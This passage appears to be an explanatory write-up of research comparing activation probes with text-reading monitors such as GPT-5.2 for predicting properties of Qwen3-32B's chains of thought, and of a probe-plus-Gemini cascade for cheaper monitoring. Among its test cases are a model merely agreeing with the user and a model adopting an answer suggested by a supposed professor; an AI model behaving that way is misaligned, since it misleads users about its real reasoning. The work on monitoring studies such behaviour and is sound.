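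In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with text-based methods on nine tasks, mostly involving chains of thought from Qwen3-32B. The text-based methods were GPT-5.2, with and without examples, and a classifier based on word frequencies. The best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best GPT-5.2 setup on six of the nine tasks.

The largest gap between the probes and GPT-5.2 was in predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within 100 tokens. To get labels, Ivanova and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each point and kept the points where at least 45 agreed. Probes trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance on the same test, predicting in at least 93% of cases that Qwen was about to stop.

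Another task was to tell whether the model gave an answer because a supposed Stanford professor had suggested it or would have given it anyway. The score was the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, so guessing would give 0.25. GPT-5.2 scored highest on familiar kinds of questions, at 0.77. On questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46, and an attention probe scored highest, at 0.67.

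Thresholds caused several of the failures. In a test of whether the model was merely agreeing with the user, a linear probe scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but fell to chance when the subject changed to sarcasm, as did GPT-5.2. The probe's AUROC fell less, so much of the loss came from thresholds chosen on the dilemmas. When the task was to predict the confidence the model would later state, an attention probe scored near zero on new subjects despite an AUROC of 0.6. Recalibration would help in such cases, but only a little when AUROC is 0.6.

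These results don't show that activations contain more than the text does. Ivanova and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks that were hard for GPT-5.2, and they note that models reading the text already do well on most realistic tasks. The probes also learned from far more examples, over 46,000 in the stopping task, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. The word-frequency classifier, trained on the same data as the probes, also beat GPT-5.2 at predicting when the model would stop, using only the text. A probe should therefore have to beat a text classifier trained on the same examples. Chan and colleagues' probe did beat ModernBERT under those conditions, though a stronger text model might have narrowed the gap.

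In principle, a reader with the prompt and the chain has all the information that a probe has, because the model computes its activations from that same text. But the probe has direct access to the model's own processing of the text, which may indicate how this particular model will continue when another reader would have to guess.

Cost is another reason to use a probe. The Google DeepMind researchers had a probe decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt also made fewer errors than Flash, although the error bars were wide.
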